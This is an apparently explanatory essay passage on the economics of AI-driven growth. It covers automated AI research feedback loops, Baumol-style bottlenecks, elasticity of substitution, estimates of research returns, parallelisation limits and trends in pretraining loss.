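The actual figure was estimated by comparing two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero. Anthropic's staff have since reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, makes them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point over the 16 points. To meet the threshold, productivity would have had to increase more than ninefold.

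Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, productivity would have risen by only about 4% per point. But the gain per point has probably been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the effect of the latest models. The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they cite has training efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% they observed. Their conclusion that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but it depends on how fast training efficiency is growing.

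A temporary acceleration is also possible. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress might be very rapid for a while, but even if the improved process eventually needed no computing power, total efficiency would only double.

Davidson and colleagues, Tadepalli, and Cunningham and colleagues all put the return to software research close to 1, meaning that a 1% increase in research effort eventually improves software by about 1%. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because the studies share some data and the economist Basil Halperin worked on two of them. They differ more in what they add to the software loop. Davidson and colleagues add chips and output, which push the total return above 1. Tadepalli adds the tasks that AI can't yet do, which can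 keep it below 1. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the wider economic loops because they are slower, so AI progress could fail their test and still accelerate once more chips arrive.

### Rapid progress in AI without rapid growth in output

In the simple version of Davidson and colleagues' model, if AI labour grows a thousandfold and can do 5% of labour's tasks in goods production, output eventually rises by only about 41%, leaving aside any gains from general research. If AI can do half of those tasks, output rises more than thirtyfold. The software loop could therefore run very fast while the economy hardly changed, because better AI research software doesn't by itself increase the share of ordinary work that machines can do.

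Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between "narrow" abilities, which help to improve AI, and "broad" ones, which raise output. An AI system can learn to write faster code by trying many versions and timing them. Managing a hospital ward or negotiating a contract gives much less frequent and less reliable feedback. If AI learns mainly where a computer can check the answer, it could become superhuman at improving its own training long before it can replace most workers. Narrow progress might still improve broad abilities, for example if an AI system discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples.

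The way researchers measure ability can hide this gap. Ord points out that a model's METR time horizon would become infinite if the model were perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work METR tests. Such a model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job.

Firms also need time to put AI to use. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The economic loop also faces political obstacles. Chips need data centres, and local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

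### How much AI research machines do now

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the automated share of research, which is needed to apply the explosion condition. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for automation, but the ratings are its own judgements. Most other evidence is about how much faster people work with AI, rather than what share of the work is automated.

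Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies each researcher's total output at least doubled, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. People may be poor judges of this, and faster work isn't always more useful.

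METR also examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, mostly by helping human researchers.

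Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation gets 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour, and that agents still worked less than people did in June 2026. A day of an agent's work may be worth much less than a day of a researcher's, so AI's share of the research may be well below its three-quarters share of the working time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is handing a growing share of development to AI, but that a system able to design its own successor is "not there yet".

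Working alone, AI does much better on some research tasks than on others. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025.

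Results have been much weaker when the question is open-ended. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors judged that they made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a very small sample. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes the agents' failure to a lack of creativity and judgement, which more targeted training might improve.

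## How bottlenecks limit the gains from automation

If AI agents do all the engineering in a research project but people still have to choose the questions, the project advances only as fast as people can choose good ones. A whole economy could have the same problem, with some work improving very quickly and the rest holding back growth. Economists have studied a version of this since the 1960s, when William Baumol and William Bowen asked why concerts and plays kept getting more expensive.

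### Baumol's cost disease

A string quartet takes four players and about half an hour to perform, just as it did two centuries ago. Factory workers now produce far more per hour and earn far more. Musicians' pay has to rise too, or people would stop becoming musicians. Since musicians play no more music per hour than before, concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and they also use it to explain the rising cost of teaching, nursing and haircuts.

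Baumol's cost disease slows the whole economy if people keep buying services whose productivity grows slowly, even as those services become more expensive. Overall productivity growth is an average of the growth in each industry, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose two industries each start with half of all spending, and productivity rises by 4% a year in one and not at all in the other. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them is 0.5, overall growth starts at 2% a year. After fifty years, the improving industry's share of spending has fallen to 27% and overall growth to 1.1%. After a century, overall growth is about 0.5%.

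Baumol compared industries, but the same arithmetic applies to the tasks that go into a single product. In Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of development, one bad component can ruin an otherwise excellent product. The theory was partly inspired by the 1986 Challenger accident, according to Conversable Economist, in which the space shuttle exploded after rubber seals called O-rings turned brittle in the cold. Charles Jones gives another example, the ASML machines that chipmakers need.

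### The value of perfect automation

Jones and Tonetti work out what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed. Start from the CES formula in the first section, and raise both sides to the power ρ:

Y^ρ = a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ

X₁ is the output of the tasks that machines will perfect, and X₂ is the output of all the others. In competitive markets, each group's share of spending equals its share of the sum on the right. Call the first group's share s. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the first term shrinks to zero as X₁ grows without limit. That leaves 1 − s of the original sum. Raising it to the power 1/ρ turns it back into output:

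new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Share of spending on the perfected tasks (s) | Output multiplies by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (half of all human work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The software row gives the 2% gain from the earlier example of free software. The second row represents AI that can do everything a remote worker does with a computer. Labour earns about two thirds of income, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for such work. With σ at 0.3, they put the gain at 18%, although the formula gives closer to 19%. With σ at 0.75, the same automation more than triples output. If σ were 1 or more, perfecting even one task would make output infinite.

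Conversable Economist reports a similar calculation from Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, in which replacing all cognitive labour, counted as half of all inputs, raises output by 19%. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2. If σ were 0.5, output would double.

These figures apply if the displaced workers stay idle. If they all move into the other half of human work instead, doubling its labour, output rises by about 48% rather than 19% with σ at 0.3, and firms could then build more machines for the remaining tasks. An accountant needs time to retrain as a nurse, so the 19% figure is a better guide to the immediate effect and the 48% figure to what might follow.

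### Evidence from computers

A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. As Charles Jones points out, its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert matrices almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. US growth has stayed close to 2% a year.

The share of income that businesses pay for computers is more direct evidence. Jones and Tonetti find that it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computers substituted easily for everything else, their share should have risen sharply as they became cheaper. Its fall suggests that σ is below 1.

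The same figures also suggest that people kept finding new uses for computers, as falling prices made old tasks almost free and new ones affordable. If σ were 0.3 and computers had gone on doing the same tasks, a thousandfold fall in the price of computing would have cut their share of income by a factor of more than a hundred. Their actual share fell by less than a third from its peak.

Charles Jones considers the possibility that growth would have fallen below its steady 2% rate without electricity, engines and computers. AI might then merely be the next invention needed to maintain that rate, and it would be hard to infer from the growth record how much any one invention contributed.

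Weak links can also explain why automation hasn't eliminated some jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, and when a machine takes over some of a job's tasks, the remaining ones can become more valuable. Charles Jones thinks a worker's pay might rise if three quarters of the job were automated but would fall if all of it were.

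The evidence from computers mostly concerns machines that do only some of the work. Charles Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but only once machines can do the vast majority of essential tasks. He also expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Bottlenecks within research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones applies the same reasoning to invention. In his model, AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

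The CES formula shows why the share of tasks that AI can do matters so much. Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI does 80% of research tasks ten times as fast as people, while the effort on every other task stays the same. Research then goes 3.6 times as fast. Making the AI another ten times faster raises this only to 4.8, whereas extending the original AI to 90% of tasks raises it to 5.3. Benjamin Jones calls the extra progress from a more capable AI the "marginal returns to intelligence". In this example, those returns are small unless greater intelligence also lets AI do tasks it couldn't do before.

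Fields differ in how much of their work happens outside a computer. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, contrasts drugs and chips, which researchers have to test physically, with software, where AI can repeat almost the whole cycle thousands of times without physical tests. The need for physical testing is another reason, besides those Ord gives, to expect the feedback through chips to be slow. Better simulations could replace some tests, and laboratories could run more tests in parallel, except where one test depends on the result of another.

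Inventions must be put to use before they can raise output. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that ideas will continue to face barriers to implementation, so large numbers of AI scientists might produce many more discoveries without a matching rise in output.

### Whether essential work stays human

Bottlenecks could disappear if machines learned to do every essential task. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which computers can perform all economically valuable work. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from non-essential "supplementary" work. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work. Some supplementary work may remain exclusively human, but a shortage of it doesn't limit the rest of the economy.

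In the long run, output becomes a simple sum:

Y = aQ + bL

where Q is computing power, L is labour, and a and b are constants. With a fixed population, all growth comes from Q. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, although wages don't. They converge to the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If the computers that could replace a worker would earn $10,000 a year in their best other use, the worker's wage would converge to $10,000 a year.

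Jones and Tonetti consider what happens if machines never learn to do the last 5% of tasks. Perfecting the other 95% would raise output by a factor of 3.6 if σ is 0.3 and those tasks account for 95% of spending. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year, so it would eventually be slower than it is today. If machines learn to do every task within a finite time, growth in their model explodes. If the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero, either outcome is possible.

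Restrepo and this 5% case reach opposite conclusions because they start from opposite assumptions about the hardest tasks to automate. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such tasks include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, helping a confused dementia patient through the night and playing professional sport. They expect people to do some of these for at least several decades, which is a much weaker claim than that the tasks will never be automated. Engineers may well build robots that can do the wiring, but sport is different because many spectators want to watch people play.

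### The race between automation and bottlenecks

While the human share of tasks is shrinking, growth depends on how fast it shrinks. Workers who lose one task can move to the tasks that are left, so each of those gets more labour. If machines are plentiful, the number of workers is constant and people don't get any better at their tasks, then in the long run

growth = x / (1 − σ)

where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The table uses this formula to show how often the human share would have to halve to sustain a given growth rate.

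| Growth per year | Human share must halve every, if σ = 0 | If σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 50 years | 70 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 3.8 years | 5.3 years |

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks in US business each year since 1950, so the share of tasks done by people halves about every forty years. Explosive growth would require automation to happen roughly ten times as fast.

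The table also shows why Davidson and colleagues can find that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks. A low σ makes rapid growth harder to reach, but doesn't rule it out. Even in the first column, where tasks can't substitute for one another at all, growth reaches 30% if the human share halves every two years and eight months.

Even if some tasks are never automated, automation could still produce the fast, very large increase in the level of output that Erdil and Besiroglu describe. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already do about four fifths of tasks. If the human share fell from 19% to 5% at the pace needed for 30% growth with σ at 0.3, and then stopped falling, growth would stay explosive for about seven years. Output would rise nearly sevenfold before the last 5% of tasks slowed growth again.

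Potlogea and Ho describe a simulation in which growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth that fast could not last long if automation stopped there. With σ at 0.5 and people initially doing all the work, making those tasks free and moving their workers to the remaining tasks would roughly double output, which takes about four years at 20% growth a year.

Forecasts of how much bottlenecks will limit growth depend on how people expect automation to proceed. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, and each task's relative difficulty is fixed in advance. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. This is a good objection, because as a scarce task takes a growing share of spending (the "cost disease"), a machine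 that can do it becomes more valuable. But there has been a large reward for automating work in hospitals and schools for decades, and they still employ a great many people, so a strong incentive to do the research doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

Coey also suggests counting AI systems as digital workers, whose number can grow with investment instead of births. In the model, a digital worker is another kind of machine, so this helps only with tasks that the AI can do. Coey's other suggestions would make a bigger difference. People and machines might do a bottleneck task together, so that better machines make the person faster, whereas Jones and Tonetti assume that each task uses one or the other. AI might also help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would lower β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Coey admits that proposing these extensions is much easier than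 modeling them.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Charles Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

### Reorganising production

The value of σ may change if firms have time to redesign their work. Jones and Tonetti point out that capital and labour substitute for each other more easily than tasks do, because firms can respond to a change in prices by moving tasks from people to machines. Redesign can also remove a task instead of automating it. Digital cameras, for example, eliminated the need to develop film. Estimates of σ from a period when most production methods stayed the same could therefore exaggerate how much bottlenecks will limit the gains from automation over several decades.

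Redesigning work around a new technology is slow, however. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) quoted the economic historian Paul David, who called the move to factories built around the electric dynamo "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". At first, many owners simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. Gains were larger once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. If AI follows the same path, bottlenecks will be strongest in the first years.

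### What double-digit growth would require

Growth can also run into limits other than what machines are able to do. Erdil and Besiroglu examine counterarguments to explosive growth that include regulation, land, energy, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, and slow automation. They conclude that none of these decisively rules out explosive growth. An objection can still make it unlikely without ruling it out.

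In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% a year in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They hold this view even though they expect rapid progress in AI and show that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth. They advise thinking about the size of the economy before its growth rate. Doubling an economy in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, and making it ten times as large in the same period takes 16.6%. Since growth would probably rise gradually from about 2%, reaching either size on time would require even faster growth later.

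Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth depends on five assumptions, all of which have to hold:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

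Regulation could make the first assumption false. A law that requires a doctor's signature on every prescription turns the doctor into a weak link, however good the machine is. Such laws can last a long time, but they would limit world output permanently only if every important country kept them. If a country with 1% of world output allowed full automation and grew by 50% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, its output would overtake that of the rest of the world combined after about twelve years. A small country would struggle to do this alone, since it would need chips, energy and materials from abroad. Regulation therefore seems more likely to delay the gains from automation than to limit them permanently, unless governments coordinate.

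Distrust of AI could also preserve human work. If companies can't rely on AI systems to do what's intended, people have to check the results, and checking becomes the bottleneck. How long this lasts depends on whether researchers can make the systems reliable.

Some economies have grown faster than Moll and Imas's baseline. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu points out that economies catching up with richer ones have often grown by 10% a year or more, so roads, factories and institutions can evidently change fast enough for such growth. But those economies could copy machines and methods that already worked elsewhere, whereas an economy at the frontier would have to invent its own.

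### Land and energy

The second assumption may fail because some physical inputs are scarce, and AI can't create more land. If land and other fixed resources receive 5% of income and everything else becomes unlimited, output can rise at most 20-fold if σ is 0.5, and 3.6-fold if σ is 0.3 (last row of the first table). At 30% growth a year, the economy would reach those ceilings after about eleven and five years, respectively. Land therefore permanently limits the level of output, unless new ideas keep reducing how much of it production needs, but the ceiling is high enough to allow a period of explosive growth first.

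The ultimate limit on energy is further away. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while sunlight reaches the Earth at about 170,000 terawatts. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 35 years. If each unit of output needs a fixed amount of energy from sources on Earth, this limit rules out a century of explosive growth, but not a decade or two. The time it takes to build power stations and grids also delays growth.

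### Demand for people and weak spending

Customers may want a person to do the work even when a machine could do it. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to shift towards a "relational sector", where the human who provides a good or service is part of its value. He compares this with the movement of 40% of American workers out of farming and into factories and offices. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* argues from the supply side that a job doesn't necessarily disappear when a prompt can do tasks that once needed a junior analyst.

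Demand for work done by humans could limit growth permanently, because better technology can't remove that demand. If services whose productivity never improves account for half of all spending, the rest of the economy has to grow by 60% a year for total growth to reach 30%. If they account for 90%, the rest has to grow by 300% a year.

How much bottlenecks limit growth depends on whether people switch to machine-made alternatives when human services become very expensive. In Restrepo's model they can, so some supplementary human work can remain without holding back growth. In Baumol's case they can't, so they spend a growing share of their money on human services. Someone who loves live music but settles for recordings when tickets cost too much fits Restrepo's model better. Nobody has yet observed how people choose when machines can make almost everything else very cheaply.

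The third assumption concerns weak spending. Workers spend most of their wages, so if income shifts from workers to the owners of machines, sales of consumer goods could lag behind the economy's ability to produce them. Firms that expect weak sales would then build fewer machines. But the owners could instead spend their income on more machines, which would also count as output. Investment in AI is currently adding to demand. According to IANS's *AI boom gives global growth lift*, the International Monetary Fund described it in September 2026 as a "positive demand shock" that was supporting the United States and parts of Asia. This doesn't show what would happen if wages collapsed. But governments can transfer income and central banks can cut interest rates, so a shortage of spending is more likely to delay growth than to stop it permanently.

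### Damage, research and the five assumptions together

Weak links also matter for the fourth assumption. Charles Jones warns that they may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks, because damaging a single link can do great harm. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system long before other AI systems can run a hospital or build a house. A single attack would have a level effect, lowering output until the economy recovered, but repeated attacks could discourage investment for as long as they continued.

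The fifth assumption is less essential than the others. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, cheap enough AI workers make growth explosive without any technical progress. Making them that cheap might take explosive research, but once they are cheap, explosive growth doesn't also require it.

Four or five assumptions can each be fairly likely and still be unlikely to all hold. Five independent assumptions, each with a 70% chance of holding, would all hold only 17% of the time. The assumptions behind double-digit growth are linked, however, because AI that could do almost any job would make both fast automation and fast research more likely. Multiplying their separate probabilities would therefore understate the chance of double-digit growth.

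## Estimates of research returns and of substitution between inputs

Whether research can be self-reinforcing depends on β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The strength of bottlenecks depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between inputs. Economists cannot observe either number directly, so they infer β from how much research past progress took, and σ from how firms changed their mix of inputs when prices changed.

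### Research productivity in the economy, chips, crops and medicine

The usual values of β, 3.1 for the US economy and 0.2 for computer chips, come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They track research productivity, which they define as the growth rate of productivity divided by research effort. If ideas stayed equally easy to find, this ratio would stay constant. They measure effort as research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, which is roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

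In the US economy, effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while growth in total factor productivity (TFP) slowed. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. In the semi-endogenous model, research productivity equals h A^(−β), so it falls β times as fast as technology improves:

β = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth of A

TFP grew by about 1.65% a year over the period, and 5.1 divided by 1.65 is 3.1. Dividing the growth of research effort (4.3% a year) by TFP growth instead gives 2.6. The two methods agree only when growth is steady, and here it was slowing.

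| Output measured | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 1930s–2000s | 5.1% | 3.1 |
| Computer chip density | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7.2 |
| Corn yields, with crop protection research | 1969–2009 | 6.2% | 4.5 |
| Cotton yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 3.4% | 2.5 |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection research | 1969–2009 | rose by 1.3% | −0.9 |

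In the chip row, β is much lower than for the whole economy, even though research productivity fell faster for chips. Doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But density doubled about every two years, or some 35% a year in continuous terms, so that decline was spread over many doublings, and chip research became only slightly harder with each one.

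For medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared years of life saved with the number of clinical trials. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but just over one by 2006. Fewer smokers or earlier diagnosis would also save lives, so this ratio is a looser measure of research productivity than the one for chips.

### What counts as research

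All these figures assume that the research in the denominator caused the progress in the numerator, so they depend on which research is counted. In the crop rows, adding research on pesticides and herbicides to research on seeds cuts β for corn by more than a third and makes β for cotton negative, which would mean that ideas were getting easier to find.

Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of light, for which a long series exists, but gave up because they could not work out whose research to count. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other things, had all made light cheaper. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey methods in *Estimating Idea Production* and consider this problem largely intractable with current techniques.

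TFP is an imperfect measure of ideas because it also rises when capital and workers move to more productive firms, and falls when they get stuck in less productive ones. If allocation improved over the twentieth century, part of the measured growth did not come from research, and the true β is higher than 3.1. If allocation has been getting worse, ideas may have improved faster than TFP, and the true β is lower. An essay in Asterisk argues that productivity might be slowing for some reason other than the popular explanation that good ideas are running out.

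Dividing spending by wages also treats every researcher as equally able. The estimate of 1.7 that Trammell and Korinek cite corrects for the falling average talent of researchers, while Roodman's reworking of similar US data gave 4. So for the whole economy, reasonable choices put β between about 1.7 and about 4, which is above the threshold of 1.5 for explosive growth from automating research alone.

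### Chess engines and other software

The exact return to research effort matters most for software, because the estimates are so close to the threshold for acceleration. The studies usually report this return as r, the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. In the equations so far, r is 1/β, and a software loop with a fixed number of chips can accelerate only if r is above 1.

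Erdil and colleagues use Stockfish, an open-source chess program, as one of their test cases. The computation it needs to play at a given strength is an unusually clean measure of software efficiency, and its developers reduced that amount between 2013 and 2024. Much of the progress came in a single jump in 2020, when they added a small neural network. The technique came from programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, so a count of Stockfish's developers leaves out some of the people who contributed to the progress.

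Counting everyone who works on game-playing programs would include the shogi programmers, but also many people whose work never helped Stockfish. A narrow count tends to make research returns look worse. Small new fields grow quickly from a low base, so measured research effort rises faster.

Erdil and colleagues therefore go beyond simple division and model efficiency as a random walk that drifts upwards, with occasional jumps. They estimate β and the other parameters by finding the values that make the data most probable. A useful measure of research effort should fit the data better than a model in which effort has no effect, but often none of the measures did. This can happen when effort and efficiency both rise smoothly, because a constant trend then fits the data about as well as a theory of research does. The results were mixed across chess and other kinds of software, and they leave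 open whether r is above 1.

For AI itself, the largest uncertainty about research input is how to treat the computing power used in experiments. Tadepalli's figures give an r of 1.07 when only staff count as effort, and 0.84 with the broader measure that Cunningham and colleagues use.

The output is uncertain too. Some improvements to AI training help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how this could inflate estimates of r. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model. The company would report that its methods had become 3.3 times as efficient. But if its chips were fixed, it would have to keep training at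 the 2025 scale, where the old methods might need only 2.5 times as much computation as the new ones.

Expressed as a growth rate, the second figure is about a quarter lower than the first, enough to reduce an r of 1.07 to 0.81. Davidson expects the real bias to be small because companies probably compare methods every few months, which leaves little time for training runs to grow between comparisons. But he is guessing about what companies do privately, and with r this close to 1, a bias of even 10% could determine whether r exceeds 1. Companies could settle the question by publishing their comparisons.

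Better training data further complicate the estimates. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of one year's training recipe and one year's collection of public text from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over those years, while better recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall, or 1.9 times as efficient each year.

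The largest training runs behind this result used only 10^19 operations, so it may not carry over to leading models, especially if recipes help more at scale. If it does carry over, a count of AI researchers leaves out the effort that went into writing, collecting and filtering the training text. Automating the researchers' work would then speed up progress less than would be expected from their number, unless AI also took over the work on data.

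### Limits on parallel research

Ten teams that start on the same problem tomorrow will duplicate some of one another's work. Growth theorists represent this by giving research effort an exponent λ of 1 or less:

growth of A = h R^λ A^(−β)

If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises the speed of progress by 68% instead of 100%, and the return r equals λ/β. This duplication does not by itself undermine estimates of r from past growth, because past researchers also duplicated one another's work and the data already reflect it. In the figures for the US economy, setting λ at 0.75 lowers β from 3.1 to about 2.4, because part of the fall in research productivity is now attributed to duplication. But β/λ, the inverse of r, is about 3.3, close to the original 3.1.

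Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, makes a stronger objection. For any positive λ, technology can advance arbitrarily fast given enough researchers. Trammell finds this implausible because only a limited amount of research can usefully be done at once. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

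Better tools raise the ceiling. An accurate simulator would let the engineers test many changes to the factory at the same time, and software that coordinates AI agents lets a project use more of them. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and the outcome depends on how fast they improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual condition for an explosion still holds.
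- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Past growth can't show which case applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually limited progress more than the ceiling did, so the ceiling had little effect on the data. Evidence that software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown would still count against a software explosion, but evidence that it has improved faster is no longer enough to predict one.

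AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since every copy can start with the same knowledge and read the same logs. This could cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work on a problem at once, though that number would still be finite. Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would. Nobody has measured this limit. Trammell suggests doing so by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, and recording when extra agents stop helping.

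### The fall in pretraining loss since early 2026

Pretraining is the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published these losses, as log-perplexity, for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. Loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

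According to the fitted lines, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, compared with 0.07 in the 39 months before it.

The sevenfold speedup alone doesn't show whether ideas in AI have become easier to find, because β relates progress to research effort and the loss figures don't measure effort. Loss also falls when a company simply trains on more chips. Estimating β would require removing the effect of larger training runs, converting the rest into an efficiency gain, and comparing that gain with the growth of staff, experiments and AI labour over the same period. The speedup fits an unchanged β if those inputs surged, and a lower β if they didn't.

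The timing of research also matters. In gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong commenter points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used computing power for which it had previously lacked a working method. If so, the research took place during the flat stretch, but its effects appeared only afterwards. Averaged over the whole period since GPT-3.5, loss fell by about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate instead of seven times.

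*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise solving problems and writing code. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training. Models were therefore improving quickly by other measures while loss fell slowly, so the loss curve exaggerates the break.

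Broader capability indexes show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports one possible reason from METR, that models differ in how well they use long outputs. The measurement is also in doubt, because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into units between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. The sample of code was also small. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz thinks that unlikely. Even if the acceleration is entirely real, it is evidence about the speed of one stage of training, and research returns would still have to be estimated.

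### Capital and labour

Economists estimate σ from how much firms increase machines per worker when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. If wages rise by 10% relative to machine costs and machines per worker rise by 5%, σ is about 0.5.

New technology also changes how many machines each worker needs, which makes σ hard to estimate. Suppose new designs would have raised machines per worker by 3% regardless of wages. Then only 2 of the 5 points are a response to prices, and σ is 0.2. Wages and technology have both risen for two centuries, so national trends alone can't separate the two effects. Each study needs a price change unrelated to changes in technology.

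Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, found that labour's share of income fell more in countries where the price of investment goods fell faster. From this they estimated that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is about 1.25. The estimate assumes that nothing else cut labour's share in the countries where those prices fell faster, but trade or weaker unions could have done so.

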